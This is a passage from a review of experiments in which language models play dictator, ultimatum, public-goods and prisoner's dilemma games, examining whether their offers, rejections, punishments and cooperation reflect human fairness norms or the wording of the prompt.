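Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made the comparison for ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They took their design from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in north-east India, where the sums ranged from 20 rupees, less than two hours' local wages, to 20,000. Polachek and colleagues added a sum of 200,000 rupees. They told each model that it started with either no money or 493 rupees, and ran every combination of game, starting money and sum 150 times per model. The table gives each model's mean gift and mean offer as percentages of the sum, averaged over the five sums.

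| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer in ultimatum game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | +15.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1 | 24.9 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | −26.3 |
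| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 |

(Two of the names need some caution. The technical identifiers that Polachek and colleagues list belong to GPT-5 for the model they call GPT-5.1, and to Claude Opus 4.5 for the one they call Opus 4.1.)

When GPT-5.1 had 2,000 rupees to divide, it offered 42.6 per cent on average (852 rupees) as a proposer and gave 12.7 per cent (254 rupees) as a dictator. It gave the extra 598 rupees, about 70 per cent of its average offer, only when the other player could refuse, so its behaviour at this stake seems mostly strategic.

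With 20 rupees, the same model offered 9.94 on average in the ultimatum game and gave 9.14 in the dictator game, so fear of refusal explains less than a tenth of the offer. With 200,000 rupees the gap was again small, at 1.4 per cent of the sum. No single value of b in the Fehr-Schmidt formula would make a dictator generous with 20 rupees, stingy with 2,000 and generous again with 200,000. Gifts also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation at 2,000 rupees of about 19 points around the mean of 12.7.

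Only half of the models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators. The other half offered less on average, although one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, offered more when the sum was 2,000 rupees. Kimi K1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave about a third of the money to players who could not refuse but offered about a twentieth to players who could. Human responders would have rejected most of Kimi's offers.

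These five models gave different amounts depending on whether the game allowed retaliation, though the change was in the wrong direction. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models failed to distinguish the two games, but a model that could not tell them apart would give the same amount in both.

Part of this gap may reflect how persuasive the instructions for each game were. Andersen and colleagues wrote their instructions to draw out low offers. The ultimatum version explains at length why a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. The dictator version, which Polachek and colleagues adapted from it, says only that the proposer should give as little as possible. If the long explanation lowered a model's offers and the blunt advice did not, the model would share equally as a dictator and offer little as a proposer, which is roughly what GPT-4 did.

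The same instructions lowered people's offers. The Indian villagers offered 19 per cent on average, compared with the usual 40. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each offered roughly twice as much as the villagers, staying closer to the usual human norm even though they read the same argument against it.

The models resembled people less in how they responded to the size of the sum. The villagers offered a smaller share as the sum grew, from 24 per cent of 20 rupees to 12 per cent of 20,000. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its share with every increase, and it started at 6 per cent. Most of the other models' offers rose and fell without a clear pattern.

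Nine of the ten models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, with GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 lowering their offers by about 15 points. The villagers' earlier earnings had no significant effect on their offers. Inequality aversion does not predict the drop in the models' offers, because a player who counted the 493 rupees as part of its lead would, if anything, offer more.

### Giving away more than half

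Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used much plainer prompts, with no advice about what a rational player should do. They asked six models to divide 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. The model either played for itself or advised a human user, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. They repeated each combination at least 50 times, starting afresh each time, and discarded answers that were incomplete or did not add up.

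They describe three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model keeps nearly everything. In "human mode" it shares roughly as people do. In "altruistic mode" it gives away considerably more than half. Most models moved between these modes as the circumstances changed. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was closest to the selfish prediction, offering an average of 7.5 per cent, while the small Llama 3.2 3B offered 67.9 per cent and Mistral 7B offered 62.3 per cent.

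Offers above half are not a stronger version of human fairness. A proposer who dislikes inequality has no reason to make them, and neither does one who fears rejection, since people almost always accept an even split.

The models' written reasons nevertheless mention refusal often. In one, Mistral recommended keeping 1 dollar and offering 9 to maximize the chance of a payoff above zero. Offering 9 dollars for that reason is overcautious rather than altruistic. Only a dictator game could show how much of the generosity would remain without the risk of refusal, and Araujo and Uhlig did not run one. They also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer.

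Some of the models' stated reasons were muddled. They included calling the ultimatum game "zero-sum", although a refusal costs both players money, and recommending tit-for-tat, which makes no sense in a single round. Araujo and Uhlig also criticise models' claims that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium. Those claims are easier to defend, since any split can be an equilibrium if the responder is committed to refusing any lower offer.

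Araujo and Uhlig suspect that preference training causes the excessive generosity by rewarding politeness. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so their data cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of the models' development.

One result fits their suspicion quite well. When the larger Llama 3.3 70B played for itself, it gave away about 92 per cent of 10 dollars by their estimate, but when it advised a human user, it recommended giving only about 20 per cent. An assistant that has learned to look after its user and claim nothing for itself might behave this way, whereas the human fairness norm gives the person dividing the money a claim to an equal share. But the other models' results support this reading less. Advising a user lowered the offers of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models by 10 to 13 points and those of the small Llama by 5, and it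 made no significant difference for Google's Gemma 3 or for Mistral.

Offers also depended on whether the responder was a human or an AI, and the effect again differed between models. A version of DeepSeek-R1 playing for itself offered a human half of the money at every stake, but its estimated offer to another AI fell from 54 per cent of 10 dollars to 6 per cent of 10,000 dollars. It may have learned that only people expect an even split. Gemma 3 did roughly the reverse, with offers about 24 points lower when the responder was human.

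GPT-5 mini, the most selfish model in the experiment, would have been a poor bargainer. When playing for itself against a person, it offered about 18 per cent, which people often reject. If people accept nothing below 25 per cent, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, it lost about 60 per cent of its potential earnings. A player who cared only about money and understood people would have offered more, so low offers are not a sign of good strategy, and high offers can come from self-interest.

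Small models often split the money evenly. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The models played 50 ultimatum games per run, usually for six runs. Seven of them offered between 47 and 51 per cent on average, and several made the same offer every time. Only one model came reliably within 5 points of the human average of 40 per cent. In the dictator game, none came that close to the human average of 28 per cent.

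A model that always offers half gives the most common human answer, so missing the human average is not a serious failure. But a model would also offer half if it had learned only that "half" is the usual reply to questions about how to split something.

### Answering unfair offers

Rejections are better evidence of a fairness norm than offers, because a selfish responder has no reason to refuse money in a single-round game. A model that has acquired the full human norm should share money and sometimes reject unfair offers.

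According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, several studies have found that language models reject low offers, as people do, unless someone tells them to maximise their money. Recent results support this for some models but not for several of the best known. When Wang and colleagues asked models for the smallest offer a responder would accept, every model except DeepSeek-V3 gave a lower figure than people did. GPT-4o answered 1 dollar out of 100 in all 100 runs.

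GPT-4o's answers are constant enough to apply the Fehr-Schmidt formula to them directly. A dictator who always gives half has a b, the weight on being ahead, of at least 0.5. A responder who accepts 1 dollar when the proposer keeps 99 satisfies 1 − 98a ≥ 0, so a, the weight on being behind, is at most 1/98, or about 0.01. GPT-4o's b is therefore at least 49 times its a, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a in people. If the formula describes GPT-4o at all, its norm is to treat others fairly but accept unfair treatment itself.

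Araujo and Uhlig also asked their six models for the lowest share a responder should accept, so their results are a test of whether language models in general are generous but accept almost anything. The figures are averages over all stakes and opponents, as percentages of the sum being divided.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
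| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Only Llama 3.3 70B fits the description, and its averages are misleading. Its average offer of 44 per cent combines cases where it gave away nearly everything with cases where it advised keeping most of the money. As a responder, it accepted almost anything in most situations. But when it played for itself against another AI, the smallest share it would accept rose from an estimated 2 per cent or so of $10 to about 53 per cent of $10,000. People, by contrast, become less willing to reject a given share as the stakes rise.

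GPT-5 mini accepted almost anything but was not generous. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B were very generous and also set high minimums for the offers they would accept. Mistral's minimum averaged close to an even split, and Llama's was at least half except when it played for itself against another AI. Gemma and DeepSeek fell in between, with offers and minimums both somewhat below the usual human level.

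Some of these minimums are advice, because when the responder was a human user, the prompt asked for the lowest share "that I should accept". An answer of "one cent" may reflect the user's financial interest, even if the model would rate such an offer as unfair.

### Does a refusal express a preference?

A model may refuse low offers for reasons other than fairness. Bin Tareaf tested this with the same twelve small models. Each model played both roles, so one that always offered half never received an unfair offer to refuse. He therefore showed every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each. A responder that refused got nothing in the ordinary version and 40 points in a second version.

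A purely selfish responder would accept every offer in the ordinary game and refuse any offer below 40 points in the second version, where refusing earns 40. Someone who refuses 20 points in the ordinary game because the split is unfair should also refuse offers below 40 in the second version. A model that merely repeats the best-known human result would refuse offers below about a third of the total in both versions, so in the second it would accept 37 points when it could have had 40.

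Qwen2.5 14B looked the most human at first. As a proposer it offered 40 per cent, exactly the human average, and as a responder in the ordinary game its minimum acceptable offer was 33 points. But when rejecting an offer earned it 40 points, that minimum fell to 10. Neither selfishness nor a dislike of unfairness explains why it became more willing to accept unfair offers when rejecting them would have earned it money.

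Two other Qwen models changed their minimum acceptable offer in the right direction but set it at the wrong level. Qwen3 32B had no minimum in the ordinary game and set one at 30 points when refusing earned 40 points, which was close to the human figure but too low for the new payoffs. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 7B refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, including even splits. Only the one reasoning model in the group set its minimum where the payoffs required.

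Bin Tareaf concludes that average behaviour in a bargaining game cannot distinguish a preference from a failure to respond to the situation. Gemma 2's high rejection rate, for example, came from refusing almost every offer, so it is not evidence of strong feelings about fairness. The models he tested are small and some are old, so larger ones may not make the same mistakes. But GPT-4o's behaviour is also hard to interpret. Half is the conventional answer to "how would you split this?", and accepting any positive amount is the textbook answer to "what is the least you would take?". GPT-4o may have a one-sided fairness norm, or it may have given the most familiar answer to each question. Changing the payoff for refusing would have helped to separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

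Experiments with emotions have the same problem. Sad or disgusted people reject more unfair offers than people in a neutral mood. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced these emotions in language models before showing them a range of unfair splits, and most of the models also became more likely to reject, so their refusals depend on more than money. But the paper suggests that the training text may already describe these effects, because the ultimatum game is so widely studied. A model could then reproduce the link between disgust and refusal from descriptions of people in that text.

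In the present evidence, giving generously but rarely refusing unfair offers is one pattern among several, and GPT-4o shows it most clearly. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3 offered nearly half and refused little, with no clear line between the offers they accepted and those they refused. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception among the large models, since it gave more than people did as a dictator but did not accept lower offers than they did as a responder. Mistral 7B is the most consistent exception among the small models, since it required about half to accept an offer in both Araujo and Uhlig's experiment and Bin Tareaf's.

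Where models share money voluntarily but also accept unfair offers, they have at most part of the human fairness norm. A population of such players would have no way to discourage a selfish proposer, who could offer 1 dollar and keep 99. Among people, some responders would reject that offer, which would make it a poor choice for the proposer.

### Models released in 2026

The experiments on offers and gifts described so far used models released in 2025 or earlier. Affonso also tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share at the same time and receive it only if the shares add up to no more than the total. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent in this game, and OpenAI's newest models asked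 for more.

This shows that near-human offers had not disappeared from the models of early 2026, but it is weaker evidence about a norm than it looks. The games ran over several rounds, so a model could also have made a generous offer to earn more in the next one. The frontier models (the most capable of their time) played against simple programs with fixed rules, and played each game only once against each opponent. Affonso's trial counts also conflict, with 54,560 given for one part of the study and only 51,906 for the whole.

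Affonso also found that models that usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand smaller shares in bargaining than models that usually defected. When models played against each other, average demands stayed between 32 and 51 per cent of the total for both kinds. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 7B was generous in bargaining but held back money from the common pool. A model's offers are thus a poor guide to how it will act in a group, where its money helps everyone and it can pay to punish those who contribute nothing.

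## How groups of language models contribute and punish

Most of the experiments on offers and gifts record one decision by a model that has no history with its partner. Repeated games with several players also show whether a model keeps contributing when others stop, whether it gives up some of its own payoff to punish free-riders, whether the punishment works, and what the model does in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. These reactions matter a great deal among people. In Fehr and Gächter's groups, contributions fell until players could punish each other.

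### A choice between two groups

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Many avoided the sanctions at first, but the groups with them grew larger and earned more. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues replicated the result with 1,008 people in seven laboratories in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023).

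In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents, all running on the same language model, play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in its group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions then saw what the others had contributed and had 20 more tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing them. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on a penalty took 3 away. Agents kept whatever they didn't spend.

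Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions, and six contribute everything while one contributes nothing. The pool of 120 tokens grows to 192, and each agent receives 27.4. With the 20 sanctioning tokens, each contributor now has 47.4 and the free-rider has 67.4. If the free-rider had contributed too, everyone would have had 52, so free-riding earned it an extra 15.4. If each contributor then spends just 1 token on a penalty, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends with 49.4, which is less than 52. But each contributor would do better by letting the others pay, and if one of the six does so, the free-rider ends with 52.4, slightly more than if it had contributed.

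The table gives the main results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding, and they took the human figures from Gürerk's experiment.

| Player | Mean contribution (of 20) | Mean payoff per round | Chose the group with sanctions | Penalties per reward | Free-riding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
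| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
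| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The last five rows are reasoning models from OpenAI. The researchers ran most models five times, but they ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once because of the cost.

The four ordinary models increased their contributions as the game went on, or at least kept them high. Contributions by o1-mini fell to zero, a more extreme version of the decline in human groups without punishment. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed about 10 tokens, half of what it had, in every round, whatever the others did. DeepSeek-V3 also contributed half in Wang and colleagues' single-round game, and half may simply be the default answer to a question about how much to give. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched between contributing and free-riding.

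Llama matched the human average, but its stated reasons are not mainly about fairness. In one round it explained that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is a mistake unless the contribution changes what others do, because in a group of seven each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Llama also mentioned that a large contribution might affect how others rewarded and punished it, which is a better selfish argument. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort such explanations into categories. Among the models with rising contributions, 92 per cent of the reasons for a contribution mentioned fostering cooperation and 85 per cent mentioned the agent's own payoff, but only 1 per cent mentioned morality or fairness. When the same models explained their rewards and penalties, 35 per cent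 of the reasons mentioned morality or fairness. Any fairness norm in these explanations therefore appears mainly in how the models judge others.

The ordinary models' preference for the group with sanctions also calls for cautious interpretation. Both the paper and an alternative set of instructions that the researchers tried describe the 20 extra tokens as going only to members of this group, although the payoffs indicate that non-members got them too. An agent that took this description literally would have had a selfish reason to join, even if it never meant to reward or punish anyone.

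### Did the reasoning models free-ride?

The paper's subtitle, "Reasoning Language Models Become Free-Riders in Public Goods Games", is a fair description of o1-mini and, based on one run, of o1-preview. It fits o3-mini much less well. That model's mean contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at OpenAI's low reasoning-effort setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, and it never free-rode at medium effort.

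Its payoff nevertheless fell, from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, and the rules of the game suggest why. Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the total. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another. A penalty destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the agent that buys it and 3 from its target. If c is the mean contribution and p is the number of penalties that an average agent buys per round, the mean payoff should be

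40 + 0.6c − 4p

GPT-4o almost never punished, so its payoff should be about 40 + 0.6 × 13.7, or 48.2 tokens, close to the reported 48.1. For o3-mini, the formula implies about 0.5 penalties per agent per round at low effort, 1.3 at medium effort and 2.6 at high effort. At high effort, the penalties destroyed more than the contributions had created, leaving agents with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Excessive punishment was at least as much of a problem in that run as free-riding, since two thirds of the contributions were 15 tokens or more.

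GPT-4o earned the most of any model, although it contributed 5 fewer tokens than Llama. When agents can destroy each other's money, high contributions don't guarantee good results for the group.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested whether the contrast between Llama and o1-mini held under different rules, with one run for each change. Llama contributed between 86 and 95 per cent of its tokens every time, and o1-mini always contributed much less. Neither model responded sensibly to a higher return on contributions. In a group of seven, raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 increases the contributor's return on each token from 0.23 to 0.36, which should make an inequality-averse player, if anything, more willing to contribute. Llama's mean contribution stayed at about 18.8 tokens, and o1-mini's fell from 5.4 to 1.4.

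### Rewards instead of punishment

People in Gürerk's experiment handed out 1.66 penalties for each reward. Every model handed out more rewards than penalties, and the ordinary models ranged from no penalties to one for every two rewards. Models such as GPT-4o behave similarly in the ultimatum game, where they share money freely but accept almost any offer. In both games, the models follow the generous part of the human norm but mostly leave out the enforcement.

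The ratio somewhat overstates the difference. Groups of Llama, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 contained no free-riders by the researchers' definition, so their members had less reason to punish. A ratio for the whole game therefore doesn't measure how these models would treat a member who contributed nothing. To measure that, researchers would have to show every model the same contributions, including some from free-riders, much as Bin Tareaf showed his responders a fixed list of offers.

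Rewards are also a weaker tool than punishment. When contributors reward only each other, each token one receives comes from another, so as a group they don't gain on the free-rider. The prospect of rewards can still persuade a free-rider to contribute, but only as long as the others keep paying.

Llama's agents contributed a lot in a group that allowed punishment, but probably not because of the threat of penalties. They still contributed 18.8 tokens on average when the researchers cut the damage of a penalty from 3 tokens to 1, and 18.5 when each penalty cost 3 tokens instead of 1.

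Other researchers have compared groups with and without a punishment stage, which tests the effect of punishment better than letting agents choose their group. Bin Tareaf found that first-round contributions were close to human ones in eight of eleven small models. Contributions did not then decline as they do among people. In four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, adding costly punishment lowered contributions, the opposite of its effect in human groups. Models that punished more tended to have larger falls in contributions (a correlation of −0.84), and the two models whose contributions did not change never punished. Falling contributions may give group members more to punish, which could explain the correlation but not why the four models contributed less when punishment was available.

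*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding a punishment stage did not raise contributions at any model size. Retaliation is a likely cause, since penalised free-riders struck back at the cooperators who had punished them. A model with 32 billion parameters aimed its penalties at low contributors, as people mostly do, but its group still did not benefit. Punishment works only if the punished player treats the penalty as a reason to contribute more and not as an attack, so a norm of punishing free-riders is of little use without a norm about how to respond to punishment.

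*Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents used punishment in every run and always ended with higher contributions than agents without it. After the initial penalties, the group kept contributing without further punishment, which is how deterrence should work. The example was selected to illustrate success, so it shows that a group of models can respond to punishment much as people do, but not how often this happens.

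### What models do with a longer memory

Agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* saw their own last five rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80. They tested seven models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. All players in a game were copies of the same model. The researchers told the players to aim for the highest total reward in the long run and to reason in writing before each choice. They also told them that another round would follow with a high probability, such as 99 per cent. Games could last up to 500 rounds.

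Under these conditions a purely selfish player has good reason to cooperate. In the earlier four-player example, each player earns 32 dollars a round if all contribute. A free-rider earns 44 dollars once, but only 20 in every later round if the others respond by never contributing again. Let q be the chance of another round. Contributing then earns 32 / (1 − q) on average and free-riding earns 44 + 20q / (1 − q), so contributing is better whenever q is above one half. When q is 0.99, contributing earns an average of 3,200 dollars and free-riding 2,024. A high rate of cooperation in Liu and colleagues' games is therefore not evidence that a model cares about fairness.

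The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in their public-goods game by the number of past rounds that each model could see.

| Model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2 | 100 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2 | 0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 100 | 74.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
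| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |

With no history, every model except Mistral almost never contributed. A short memory made most of them far more cooperative, presumably because they could now reciprocate. With longer memories, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept cooperating, while the other five cooperated less. Size does not explain the difference, since cooperation fell to 4 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the seven judging by the parameter counts in their names.

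The decline also depends on the game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every memory length of one round or more. One possible reason is that a player who stops cooperating in a two-player game hurts only the partner who defected. In a public-goods game without sanctions, a player who stops contributing also hurts members who did nothing wrong, and they may stop too. Across the four games, more memory lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

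Liu and colleagues tested whether the models failed because their prompt was long or because of what it contained. In a trust game, where one player hands over money that the other may or may not return, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so content matters more than length. They argue that an occasional defection provokes a retaliation, and that both stay on the record for many rounds and lead to more defections.

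When one copy of GPT-OSS-20B saw 2 past rounds and its two partners saw 80, the copy with the shorter memory cooperated 33 percentage points more often. Its short memory had much the same effect as forgiveness. In their written reasoning, models with longer memories used words about trust and working together less often, but words about risk and betrayal about as often. Some models kept cooperating even though they mentioned past defections in up to about 90 per cent of their explanations.

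Having the models answer without written reasoning often reduced the decline, although it did not always remove it. Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on explanations from the public-goods game that focused on the long-term future. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. They chose the explanations for their style rather than the final decision, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate as much as to think ahead. Either way, a modest amount of further training changed how the model treated its partners in several games.

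These results complicate the finding that contributions among models do not decline the way human contributions do. Experimenters decide how much of the game's history to show a model, and a group may keep cooperating only because that history is short. The results are also evidence against attributing every collapse in cooperation to selfishness. As Gemma-3-12B's memory in the trust game grew from 2 rounds to 80, its cooperation fell from 51 to 10 per cent and its reward fell from 8.6 to 5.2, a loss that a competent selfish player would have avoided.

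### Where newer models agree and differ

Affonso's comparison of 25 models covers the widest range of developers. The cooperation rates quoted earlier range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the paper's supplement, these rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games with m values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

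Affonso concludes that models are similar in competitive skill but differ in cooperation. He measures similarity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.06 for success at coordinating with a partner and 0.11 for strategic depth, a score for how well a model reasons about what others will do. These values make the models look more alike than they are, because coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent and two players choosing at random between two options would coordinate half the time. Still, the models differ far more in how often they cooperate.

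Affonso reports little about the three fairness games in the comparison. OpenAI's newest models offered less in the ultimatum game than Anthropic's did, but Affonso does not say how much less. The models also played the dictator game and a game of third-party punishment, in which an observer can pay to reduce the earnings of a dictator who kept too much, but the paper gives no figures for either. Figures for third-party punishment would have been especially useful because the observer has lost nothing and gains nothing by punishing, so paying to do it is hard to explain except by a norm.

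The results also do not show any developer's models becoming steadily more or less cooperative as they become more capable. OpenAI's steep fall comes from comparing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model, though the cooperation rate still fell sharply from GPT-4o Mini (50.3 per cent) to GPT-5 Mini (6.3 per cent). Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would find it defecting 33 times as often, but by his own figures it defects slightly less than twice as often (94 per cent of the time instead of 50). Among OpenAI's larger models, the cooperation rate fell from 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 for GPT-5.4. Google's smaller Flash models became more cooperative, but the rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

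The four frontier Claude models had cooperation rates of 69 to 71.5 per cent, compared with 39 to 40 per cent for Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models. Some of this gap comes from the opponents, because the frontier models played only against simple programs, while the cheaper ones also played each other. After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, and Haiku 4.5's 50 per cent. Both models mostly cooperated after their partner cooperated and almost never after it defected. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's and Haiku had kept its own pattern of responses, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 percentage points higher, closing nearly half the gap. This correction is rough, because some of the programs cooperated more with Opus in response to its own cooperation.

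### The last round

A repeated game of known length separates fairness that benefits the player from fairness that doesn't. A selfish player may cooperate in earlier rounds to keep its partner cooperating, but it has nothing to gain from cooperating in the last round.

Affonso told the models that they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and 54 per cent of ninth rounds, but in none of its 61 tenth rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero, and GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent. These models behaved as the orthogonality argument predicts for a player whose fairness is instrumental, because they all but stopped cooperating once cooperation could no longer be reciprocated. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than people do on average over the ten rounds, but less than they do in the last round, when cooperating was certain to lower its payoff.

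Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56 per cent of ninth rounds and 57 per cent of tenth rounds, far above the 10 to 20 per cent usual among people in a last round. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, noting that its explanations still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. He also allows that it may not have worked backwards from the end of the game. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves and 4.5 per cent of their defections, so a rule of copying the partner's last move would produce nearly the same numbers. People who follow such a rule in the last round are usually said to have a norm of reciprocity. That term may also describe the model, provided it doesn't imply that the model knew what the last round meant and chose to be fair regardless. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 61 to 32 per cent in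 the last round, so Anthropic's models do not all behave alike here.

### Playing against copies

Guzman Piedrahita et al. and Liu et al. filled each group with copies of one model. This makes a group's behaviour easy to attribute to the model, but it also exaggerates differences between models.

Suppose a model contributes a fixed number of tokens, a, plus 0.9 times the others' average contribution in the previous round. A group of copies settles where the contribution c equals a + 0.9c, so c is ten times a. Every copy ends up contributing all 20 tokens if a is 2, but only 5 if a is 0.5. Against partners who always contribute 10, the same two models would contribute 11 and 9.5. In groups of copies, this small difference in generosity is enough to make one model look like Llama and the other like o1-mini, because each copy reacts to partners that share its tendency.

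Testing a model only with copies of itself also doesn't show how it treats players unlike itself. A generous model grouped with its copies rarely meets a free-rider, so we don't learn whether it would punish one or whether a single free-rider could ruin the group's cooperation. Affonso had 16 of his models play both with their own copies and with each other. Most cooperated with other models about as much as with their copies, or less. Because copies in a group react to one another, five runs with seven copies each provide five observations of a group rather than 35 independent observations of a player.

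A model that cooperates with copies of itself may not cooperate in general, as Llama-3.3-70B shows. It contributed 94 per cent of its tokens in *Corrupted by Reasoning* and cooperated in practically every round of Liu and colleagues' public-goods game once it could see any history. In Affonso's games it cooperated 19.9 per cent of the time. Its partners there were less cooperative, but that does not fully explain the difference, because it cooperated after only 14 per cent of their cooperative moves and after 22 per cent of their defections. The way Affonso labelled the options may partly explain it. He used neutral letters, and according to the supplement the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next, so a model that simply repeated letters from the record could look contrary without responding to its partner.

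Researchers can also change the instructions along with the situation they mean to study. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had copies of one small model play the prisoner's dilemma in each tournament. The tournaments involved repeated play between individuals, rivalry between two teams of three, or both. Two of the three models tested cooperated most when repeated play and team rivalry were combined, which matches a theory of how human cooperation evolved. But Tonini and Galke told the agents to seek the highest personal score under repeated play, the highest group score under team rivalry, and both when the conditions were combined. The agents may have cooperated more because rivalry brings a team together, or because the prompt gave them a different goal.

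## Whether the results measure a norm or the wording of the prompt

Nearly every experiment described so far has a milder version of the problem with Tonini and Galke's instructions, because the prompt is the model's only source of information about the particular game. If the amount a model gives changes whenever an experimenter rephrases the prompt, that amount is poor evidence of an inherited norm.

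### Rephrasing the request

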